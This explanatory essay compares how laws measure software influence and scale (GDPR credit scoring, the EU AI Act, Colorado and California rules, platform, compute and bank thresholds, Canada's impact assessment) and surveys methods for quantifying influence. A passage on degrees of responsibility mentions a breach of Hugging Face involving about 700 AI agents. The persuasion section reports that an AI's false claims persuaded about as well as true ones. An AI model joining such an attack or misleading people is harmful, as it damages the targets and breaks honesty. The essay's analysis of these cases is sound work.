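Regulators often face the problem that operators control the evidence. Several laws already attach consequences to how far software influences a decision, or to how large a platform, AI model or bank has become. Their drafters had to define influence clearly enough for regulators and courts to recognise it, though they were not considering legal status for AI.

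### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision themselves.

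SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

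The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led lenders to refuse loans "in almost all cases". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that this factual finding is what made the score a decision. The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had also referred to lenders' "consistent practice", according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The same score could therefore be a decision or mere information, depending on how often the bank that receives it follows it.

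Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. This matters to applicants because a lender usually can't explain a score that another company calculated.

The Court's test measures reliance on the score, which is easier to observe than how many outcomes the score changes. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 60 of them anyway because of their incomes. The score changed 35 outcomes. The Court's phrase "almost all cases" refers to the 95 refusals, and applying it did not require the Court to estimate how many of them the score caused.

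### Material influence in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classes systems in listed fields such as recruitment, credit and asylum as high-risk, and will require their developers and users to meet standards on testing, records and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions must apply:

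- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's usual grading, without replacing the human assessment.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

These conditions describe the system's task and do not require anyone to measure its effect. The Act's preamble cites translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work, yet a mistranslated date could ruin an asylum application. The developer also makes the first assessment, but must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

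The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. Most scoring and ranking software is therefore ineligible, however little it influences decisions, so a system that scores job applicants would be high-risk even if the recruiter ignored the score.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. A factor was substantial if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, so nobody would have had to prove that it did. The Act never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original's start date of 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

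The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that people use to "materially influence" an important decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options. In principle, proving an actual effect is harder than proving the capacity to have one.

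The state's attorney general may issue rules to clarify the definition. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on two versions. The broad version would count any output with more than a trifling effect, even if other factors mattered more. The narrow version would count an output only if it was a substantial factor.

Both versions contained the same presumption. Suppose software scores an employee for promotion, the manager sees the score before deciding, and the decision agrees with it. The law would then presume that the score influenced the decision unless the employer showed otherwise. The versions differed in what the employer could show:

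| | Evidence against influence |
|---|---|
| Broad version | The manager recorded an independent judgement before the score was available, never saw the score, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off that settled the matter |
| Narrow version | The manager analysed substantial other information that supported the decision, understood that information, and had authority to decide on the basis of it |

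A manager who saw the software's score first, then interviewed every candidate and promoted the top scorer, would have a good case under the narrow version and a weak one under the broad version. Neither version measures influence directly. For example, a manager who rated a candidate 8 out of 10, saw the software's score of 3 and settled on 6 would have been influenced by the software while still disagreeing with it.

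The department published a revised draft on 6 October. The draft's standard is closer to California's but keeps a rebuttable presumption, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The presumption applies to a promotion score even if the manager also interviews every candidate and reads their files, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

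Business groups want a narrower test. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a narrower presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. At a hearing on 26 October, speakers disagreed most clearly about cases in which the software and an independent human reviewer reach the same result, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Such cases are a real problem because good software and a good reviewer should often agree.

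In Colorado, a company whose software materially influences a decision must tell people that it uses the software. If someone loses a job or a loan, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role. The person can also correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) adds that enforcement still depends on a pending lawsuit involving xAI, an AI developer.

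The law also leaves out some influential software. Advertising, search and content moderation do not count as important decisions, so a recommendation feed could influence millions of people without being covered. Tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review are outside the definition too, even though a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could affect the result as much as a low score.

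### California and the human reviewer

California's test concerns the human being more than the software. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), technology falls within the rules on automated decisions only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. That happens when a business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must:

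1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a reviewer used as a key factor. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that the agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism.

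The final version is easier to apply, but it can miss considerable influence. A qualified loan officer might study every file and still give the score so much weight that it changed a third of the outcomes. Because the officer would count as involved, the rules would not cover the score. From 1 January 2027, the duties of companies whose systems are covered include giving notice before using the technology and responding to people who want to opt out or obtain information about it, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

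### One hiring decision under four laws

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. A delivery company's software ranks 40 applicants for one job. A manager reads the top 10 files and hires the applicant ranked first, while nobody reads the other 30.

| Law | The 30 whose files nobody read | The 10 whose files the manager read |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very probably covered | Covered only if the manager's review is a formality |
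| EU AI Act | High-risk, because ranking applicants is profiling | High-risk for the same reason |
| Colorado's revised draft | Presumed influence, which would be hard to rebut | Presumed influence, which the company could try to rebut |
| California | Covered | Not covered if the manager meets all three conditions |

The four laws lead to the same result for the 30 applicants the ranking removed, because it clearly decided their outcome, but to different results for the 10 who remained. For those 10, the ranking's influence depends on how the manager reasoned, and the laws use different substitutes for that information. The AI Act uses the type of software, Colorado uses agreement between output and outcome, and California uses the reviewer's knowledge and authority.

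### Platforms above a size threshold

Other laws measure scale instead of influence on particular decisions. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses need in order to reach customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position. The Act presumes each of these from figures:

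- The company has a significant impact if its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value was at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same platform service in at least three member states.
- The service is an important gateway if it had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year.
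- The company's position is entrenched if the service met both user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

Forty-five million is about a tenth of the EU's population. A gatekeeper has duties such as letting users uninstall apps and not ranking its own products above competitors'.

Market value is a better measure of what investors expect than of what a company has done. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that its high value came mostly from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in July 2024, partly because the value reflected ByteDance's financial strength and its ability to make money from its users.

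The European Commission can depart from the thresholds in either direction. In 2023, it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways even though they met the thresholds. In 2024, it applied the rules to Apple's iPadOS, which had too few users to meet the thresholds. A company may not split a service into parts to stay below the thresholds, a rule that would stop the insurer in the earlier example from dividing one claims service into ten.

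### Models above a computing threshold

The AI Act has a separate test for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

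A common approximation for the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, just above it. The two models might be almost equally capable, and neither figure depends on who uses them, so a model could pass the threshold before it had affected anybody.

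Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for designating a model below the computing threshold, including its benchmark performance, its autonomy, the tools it can use and, as evidence of use, its number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the number of users can be a poor measure of influence, since 10,000 firms could register for a model and hardly use it, and a single government could use a model to decide every benefits claim in the country.

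### Banks that would be hard to replace

Banking regulators have the most developed of these measures. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, began to score the largest banks by how much damage their failure could do. Five categories count equally:

| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, including loans |
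| Interconnectedness | What the bank owes other financial firms and what they owe it, plus its own outstanding securities |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, underwriting and trading |
| Complexity | Holdings such as derivatives and assets that are hard to value |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities in other countries |

A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). If an invented bank scores 100 for size, 120 for interconnectedness, 400 for substitutability, 80 for complexity and 100 for cross-border activity, its overall score is:

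(100 + 120 + 400 + 80 + 100) ÷ 5 = 160

A bank that scores 130 or more normally counts as "systemically important" and must hold extra capital of at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets. If the same bank scored only 100 for substitutability, which covers services that other banks might struggle to take over, its total would be 100 and it would avoid the extra requirement.

Most of the other tests don't consider replacement, which was a serious problem for Wojtczak's test of absence. A similar measure for AI could distinguish a model that hospitals could replace in an afternoon from one they had built their procedures around. The categories would need to differ, because software can spread much faster than a bank can open branches.

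Weighting is also a matter of judgement, because people can still disagree about which kinds of impact matter most when a formula's inputs are precise. The Basel Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because the category would otherwise affect some banks' results more than intended. Supervisors can also adjust the outcome in exceptional cases.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The questionnaire produces a percentage and one of four levels:

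| Level | Share of the maximum score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and continuing |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent |

The assessment covers effects on rights, health and economic interests, and on the sustainability of ecosystems. A department adds up its risk points, then deducts 15% from the total if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available for them.

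Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for disability payments. A simplified questionnaire with a maximum of 100 risk points might give this result:

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the project | 5 | 10 |
| System and algorithm | 13 | 20 |
| Type of decision | 6 | 10 |
| Effects on applicants | 20 | 35 |
| Data | 12 | 25 |
| **Total** | **56** | **100** |

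With a score of 56%, the system is at Level III, and a human must make the final decision. If the department's safeguards receive 85% of the available points, the system's score falls by 15%, to 47.6%, and it drops to Level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. If the safeguards received 79%, the score would stay at 56%.

This combines a system's influence with its safeguards, which any test for legal status would have to measure separately. A rejected applicant loses the same payment whether or not the department has trained its staff and tested its data. Safeguards make a wrongful rejection less likely, which is a good reason to relax a rule, but they do not make the system less influential.

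The department also answers the questions itself, but it has to publish the results, so outsiders can at least challenge an implausible answer. The advantage of levels is that they keep controls proportionate, since a system that schedules appointments does not need the same controls as one that removes someone's income.

### Bright lines and open standards

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules, which depend on a definite fact such as a number of users, from open standards, which leave a judgement to whoever applies them. Most of the tests above combine the two. The Digital Markets Act, for example, sets an open standard, presumes that companies above certain numerical thresholds meet it, and allows them to rebut that presumption.

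Numerical thresholds are more predictable than qualitative tests. A developer can estimate its training computation before it spends any money, whereas a credit agency may not know whether lenders draw "strongly" on its scores until a court examines their habits. But thresholds still need clear definitions. Someone has to decide whether a person who opens an app by accident is an active user, and whether training computation includes the calculations that produce synthetic training data, as it does under the AI Act's preamble.

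A company can evade a bright line by stopping just short of it. Banks can shrink certain activities at the end of the year, when regulators measure them, and expand them again in January. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Under an open standard, a company can evade the rule by creating the right paperwork. Employers can learn from Colorado's list of evidence which records to create, and a manager could write down an "independent" judgement that was only a guess at what the software would conclude.

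Some avoidance achieves what the law intends. A score has less influence if a manager reads the files before seeing it, and a bank has less influence if it permanently becomes smaller. Avoidance is a problem when it changes the measurement but not the influence. A regulator can discourage this by measuring at unpredictable times or by checking whether reviewers ever depart from the software's advice.

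Bright lines also become outdated faster, especially in AI. Very few models had passed the AI Act's computing threshold when legislators agreed on it in December 2023. Many more have passed it since, and better training methods now produce similar capabilities with less computation. The threshold also excludes the computation a model does each time someone uses it, and increasing that computation can improve its performance. The European Commission can amend the threshold without a new Act, but it must first recognize that the threshold is outdated.

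The banking score avoids this problem by using shares of a total. But if every bank doubled in size, the scores would stay the same even though the whole system had become more dangerous. Open-ended legal standards adapt more easily. The "draws strongly" test would apply to a chatbot's advice as well as to a credit score, although the judges were considering only the credit score.

For duties, a low numerical threshold that companies can rebut is probably the best compromise. It gives most companies a clear answer, and mistakes do limited harm. A small company wrongly required to send notices would lose some money, which is much easier to correct than a mistaken grant of property or immunity.

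### Duties on organisations, rights for the people affected

None of these tests gives anything to the system whose influence it measures.

| Test | What it measures | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and *OQ v Land Hessen* | Reliance on an automated result | The company that produces the result, and the lender for its own decisions |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system's task and its influence on outcomes | The developer and the organisation using it |
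| Colorado | More than trivial influence on an outcome | The developer and the business using it |
| California | Whether a qualified person decides | The business |
| Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, and users | The company |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Training computation, capability and reach | The developer |
| Banking score | Damage from failure | The bank |
| Canadian assessment | Risk to people and ecosystems, less credit for safeguards | The department |

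The banking score comes closest to an exception, because regulators impose the duties on the same bank that they measure. But the bank was already a legal person by registration, and a higher score only adds to its obligations.

Several of the tests give rights to the people affected. The woman the lender refused had a stronger claim to an explanation because SCHUFA's score was influential. For the same reason, a rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for human review. Senate Bill 26-189 also states that using automated technology does not excuse a company from any legal obligation, so an operator cannot use its system's influence as a defence.

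These tests show that the law can measure a system's impact and act on it without recognising the system. That does not mean recognition would be a mistake. As a supporter of legal status can point out, these laws had other purposes, so the fact that they do not mention rights for AI systems is not an argument against such rights.

These tests would even cover some uses of an AI agent with no owner. A lender that relied on the agent's scores would still be the business using them and would owe applicants an explanation. The tests would be much less useful if the agent lent its own money, because no organisation would be making the decision.

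### What changes if impact earns rights

Today, companies have a reason to make their systems look less influential. SCHUFA said it only supplied information, and American trade associations are asking Colorado to count fewer outputs as influential. If an AI system could gain rights by having a large impact, and those rights were valuable to its owner, the owner would have a reason to make the system look more influential.

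Suppose a platform has 44 million users, and passing 45 million would bring duties that cost €20 million a year. The company would pay up to €20 million a year to stay below the threshold. Now suppose that passing 45 million would also give the platform's AI system a separate legal status that limited the company's liability, a benefit worth €50 million a year. The company would then gain €30 million a year by passing the threshold, so it would pay up to that amount to add another million users.

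A company could increase its AI system's measured impact by giving the service away, making it difficult to leave, or telling employees to follow the system's advice without checking it. The last two would make people worse off. Harmful effects would also count unless the law excluded them, so a system that wrongly refused a million loans would have had an enormous impact.

Banking offers some evidence that companies respond in this way. Before 2008, many investors expected governments to rescue the largest banks, which let those banks borrow more cheaply. Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004 and estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in eight deals that took them above $100 billion in assets, a size that many people considered too big to fail. The estimate depends on how much the buyers would otherwise have paid, but it suggests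 that banks were willing to pay to become larger even though the benefit was informal. Large banks must now hold extra capital, partly to offset that advantage.

The rules of evidence would have to change too. Colorado's presumption works because employers hold the records and would prefer not to be covered. If coverage were a reward, an employer could trigger the presumption by telling managers to look at the score and agree with it. The applicant for legal status would have to prove the system's impact, and an independent body would have to check that the applicant had not manufactured that impact.

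A defender of the impact criterion could avoid the reversal by using impact only to impose duties, as these laws already do. Owners would also gain much less from inflating the figures under the weak reading, in which a large impact only prompts an inquiry into legal status. They might still inflate them to get an inquiry, though, if officials found it hard to refuse status to a system that millions of people already depended on.

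## How influence on decisions and surroundings can be quantified

To check whether an owner has exaggerated an AI system's impact, an official would need to know what would have happened without the system. Nobody can observe this directly. For example, a loan officer who has seen an AI score cannot decide the same application again without knowing the score. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing cases or people that are as similar as possible except for whether the system was involved.

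### One thousand loan applications

Suppose a bank's loan officers would approve 620 of 1,000 applications without AI. After seeing an AI score for each one, they change 110 of those approvals to refusals and 30 refusals to approvals.

| | Approve with the score | Refuse with the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve alone** | 510 | 110 | 620 |
| **Refuse alone** | 30 | 350 | 380 |
| **Total** | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

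The approval rate falls from 62% to 54%, a net change of 8 percentage points, but the officers changed 140 decisions, or 14% of the total. The net figure is smaller because the 30 new approvals offset 30 of the 110 new refusals. If there had been 70 changes in each direction, the approval rate would have stayed the same even though 14% of applicants received a different answer.

Both figures compare the AI score with no score. Without the AI system, a bank might use a simple scorecard that adds up points for factors such as income and past defaults. Suppose the scorecard would have changed 120 of the 140 decisions in the same way, and no others. Compared with the scorecard, the AI system changed only 20 decisions, so its added impact is 2%.

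All these figures are correct, so the company selling the score could honestly advertise the 14%, and a bank that wanted to avoid regulation could honestly report the 2%.

### Study designs for each figure

The bank could estimate the net change by showing officers the score for a random half of the applications and hiding it for the rest. Random selection makes the two halves similar on average, so the difference between their approval rates is an estimate of the 8-point change.

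This trial would not reveal the 14%, because each application receives only one decision. Approval rates of 62% and 54% could result from officers changing only 8% of decisions, all from approval to refusal, or from officers changing 84%, in which case 160 applicants would get a loan either way.

To find the 14%, each officer has to record a decision before seeing the score, then decide again after seeing it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment, used this order because researchers can't tell from a single choice that matches the AI's recommendation whether the worker followed the AI or reached the same answer independently.

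Deciding twice can skew the result, because officers may defend an answer they have written down or change their minds simply because they have looked at the file again. A second group could decide twice without seeing the score. If that group changed 3% of its decisions, the score would probably account for about 11 of the 14 percentage points.

Estimating the added impact requires a group that uses the scorecard. If the scorecard would have turned 95 approvals into refusals and 25 refusals into approvals, a trial with three groups would find approval rates of about 62% without a score, 55% with the scorecard and 54% with the AI score. By the usual statistical standards, the bank would need about 600 applications per group to reliably detect the 8-point difference between the AI score and no score, but about 39,000 per group to detect the 1-point difference between the AI score and the scorecard.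 To identify the 20 individual decisions, the bank would have to show the same officers both tools for the same application, and the order in which they saw the tools might affect their decisions.

### A randomised trial of bail decisions

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to demand cash bail. A risk assessment used each person's age and criminal record to estimate whether they would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommended one of the two options. Court employees gave the judge the assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit, so the selection was essentially random.

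In the preliminary data, the judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the assessment and in 705 of 948 cases with it, or about 75% in each group. Measured by the net change, the assessment had almost no influence.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) splits a slightly updated version of the data by what the assessment recommended.

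| Recommendation | Cash bail without the assessment | Cash bail with the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Receiving the assessment made the judge more lenient when it recommended a signature bond and stricter when it recommended cash bail, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Agreement with the recommendation rose by about 5.6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the assessment must therefore have changed at least roughly that share of decisions, though the trial cannot show which ones.

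The assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, so influence cannot be taken as a measure of benefit. Accuracy is also hard to establish, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved if given a signature bond.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, still describes this as the first field trial to randomise risk assessments and test their effect on judicial decisions. The assessment was a weighted list of nine factors, much like a simple scorecard. The trial therefore compares decisions made with a scorecard to decisions made without a score, and does not estimate what more advanced AI would add.

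The other evidence from courts is weaker. According to *Man and machine*, participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice, but they were not judges deciding what to do with real defendants. The review also cites an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment after courts adopted risk assessments. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. For example, a county that adopts an assessment as part of a campaign to jail fewer people might have jailed fewer people anyway.

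### The weight of advice

If a decision is a number rather than a yes or no, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. The usual formula is:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 10%, sees an AI estimate of 30% and settles on 20%. The weight of advice is (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.5. An officer who ignored the AI would score 0, and one who adopted its estimate would score 1.

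*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their judgments 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A company could therefore increase its system's measured influence by describing the system as an expert, without changing the advice.

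An average can also hide very different behaviour, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. If half the officers ignore the AI and half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as if every officer had moved halfway towards its answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that people answering questions with a language model tended either to adopt its answer or to keep their own.

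The formula is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, and undefined when they are equal. One participant in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* began with 600, saw advice of 544 and ended with 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. Researchers usually remove or trim such values, but this can affect the result. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) obtained an average weight of 0.41 for a personal AI after excluding cases where the advice was close to the first estimate and trimming the remaining values. A statistical model fitted to the forecasts gave 0.55. The model's margin of error, 0.36 to 0.70, includes both results, but a legal threshold of 0.5 would fall between them.

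In the same experiment, some participants also saw a second recommendation, from an "enterprise" AI. For them, the personal AI's weight was only 0.28, compared with 0.37 for the enterprise AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. An AI's influence thus depends partly on what other advice is available.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimates. The AI estimates influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and had more influence under time pressure.

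The experts performed better overall with the AI. But in about 7% of cases, an expert replaced a correct assessment with an incorrect one the AI had suggested. The weight of advice cannot distinguish these cases from corrected mistakes, because the formula does not include the right answer. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may have been ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

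### Persuasion by AI and by human experts

Persuasion researchers can measure how much someone's opinion changes and compare the result with what another persuader would have achieved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 18,978 conversations.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. Comparing the groups removes any change caused simply by having a conversation or answering the question twice.

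| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat. But a campaign that replaced professional canvassers with AI would gain only 5.9 points.

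The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters before coaching. The same kind of model can therefore have very different effects depending on how a company deploys it, so a figure for "the model" may instead reflect the settings of one service.

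The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. The money was real, but the sum was small, and the participants had already agreed to take part in a paid study.

False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. A 13-point change in opinion could therefore mean that the AI had informed people or misled them.

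### Degrees of responsibility

Removing one cause may make no difference if others would have produced the same result, as with the insurer's interchangeable copies. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that gives each cause some responsibility in such cases. They count the smallest number of other changes, N, that would make the outcome depend on the cause in question:

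Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of the others had voted differently, the candidate would have won by 6 to 5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. N, the smallest number of other votes that must change before a voter's own vote is decisive, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), or 1/6. If the vote had been 6 to 5, N would be 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility would be 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

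The formula could apply to the breach of Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents took part. If the attack had needed at least 500 of them, 200 others would have had to drop out before any one agent became necessary. Each agent's degree of responsibility would then be 1/201, or about 0.5%. The number actually needed is unknown, and finding it would require reconstructing the attack in detail.

These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. The degrees of eleven voters with 1/6 each add up to almost 2, and those of six decisive voters add up to 6. A court would need another rule to divide damages in proportion to them.

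The result also depends on how an investigator models the event. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Under a simple model, her degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the bottle would depend on her throw if Billy had not thrown. Under a more detailed model, her degree is 1 if the investigator may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses. If the investigator rules that situation out because Billy's aim is perfect, her degree is 1/2 again. An investigator would face the same choice with an AI copy that has a replacement ready to take over, and could not settle it from computer logs alone.

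Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting. If ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one of them, chosen at random, has a live bullet, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may base the probabilities used to calculate blame more on what someone should have known than on what they did know. Neither measure accounts for a person's intentions or the other actions they could have chosen.

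### Power in a weighted vote

Degree of responsibility can also hide large differences in size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them between the candidates. Another voter on the winning side has a single vote but still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 500–500 split by the first voter counts as only one change and would make the single vote decisive.

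The Banzhaf index measures power by how often each voter is decisive across all winning combinations of voters. Suppose committee members A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass.

| Winning combination | Votes | Members whose withdrawal would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A is decisive three times, and B and C once each, so A has 3/5 of the power and the others have 1/5 each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote gives C, because each can win with A's support but not without it.

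The same arithmetic applies to software that combines scores. If a bank approved a loan only when the applicant scored at least 51 of 100 points across several checks, an AI check that gave either 0 or 1 point could have as much power over the decision as another check that gave either 0 or 49. Lawmakers who relied on the stated weights would therefore misjudge the AI's influence.

The index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely. If B always voted with A, C's vote would never matter. The Shapley–Shubik index instead considers the orders in which members might join a winning side, and gives A 2/3 of the power and the others 1/6 each. Both indices also require fixed weights and a definite rule for combining them, and a judge who reads a risk score along with the rest of a file has neither.

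### Empowerment and a system's surroundings

Researchers can measure many of a system's effects on physical or digital surroundings by comparing conditions with and without it. A city could switch a traffic-control system on and off in alternate weeks and compare the delays. But before anyone deploys a system, a regulator may want to know how much it could change its surroundings.

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of an agent's control over what happens next. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here, the agent's actions are the message and the later state is what arrives at the other end:

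Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, S′ is the later state, and I is their mutual information, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions.

If each of four actions reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With sixteen such actions, it is 4 bits. If every action leads to the same state, empowerment is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. An agent controlling a two-setting valve has 1 bit of empowerment if the control always works, but only about half a bit if the control does the opposite of what the agent intended 11% of the time.

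Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it does, so a robot that stood still for a year could have the same empowerment as one that rebuilt a factory. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) makes this distinction explicitly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the behaviour that achieves the maximum only to score the situation, not to predict what the agent will do.

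Empowerment also does not measure harm or value. A reliable switch provides 1 bit of empowerment whether it controls a lamp or opens a dam's floodgates. A machine that can mix 1,024 shades of paint provides 10 bits, even though opening the floodgates could do more harm.

In its original form, empowerment includes only effects that the agent can observe, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes. A system that sent a million emails and never saw a reply might score very low. A regulator could instead use states of the world that matter to other people, but would then have to decide how finely to divide them. A system that controls a town's floodgates would score higher if every centimetre of floodwater counted as a separate state than if the town counted only as flooded or dry. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation,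 so researchers often use approximations.

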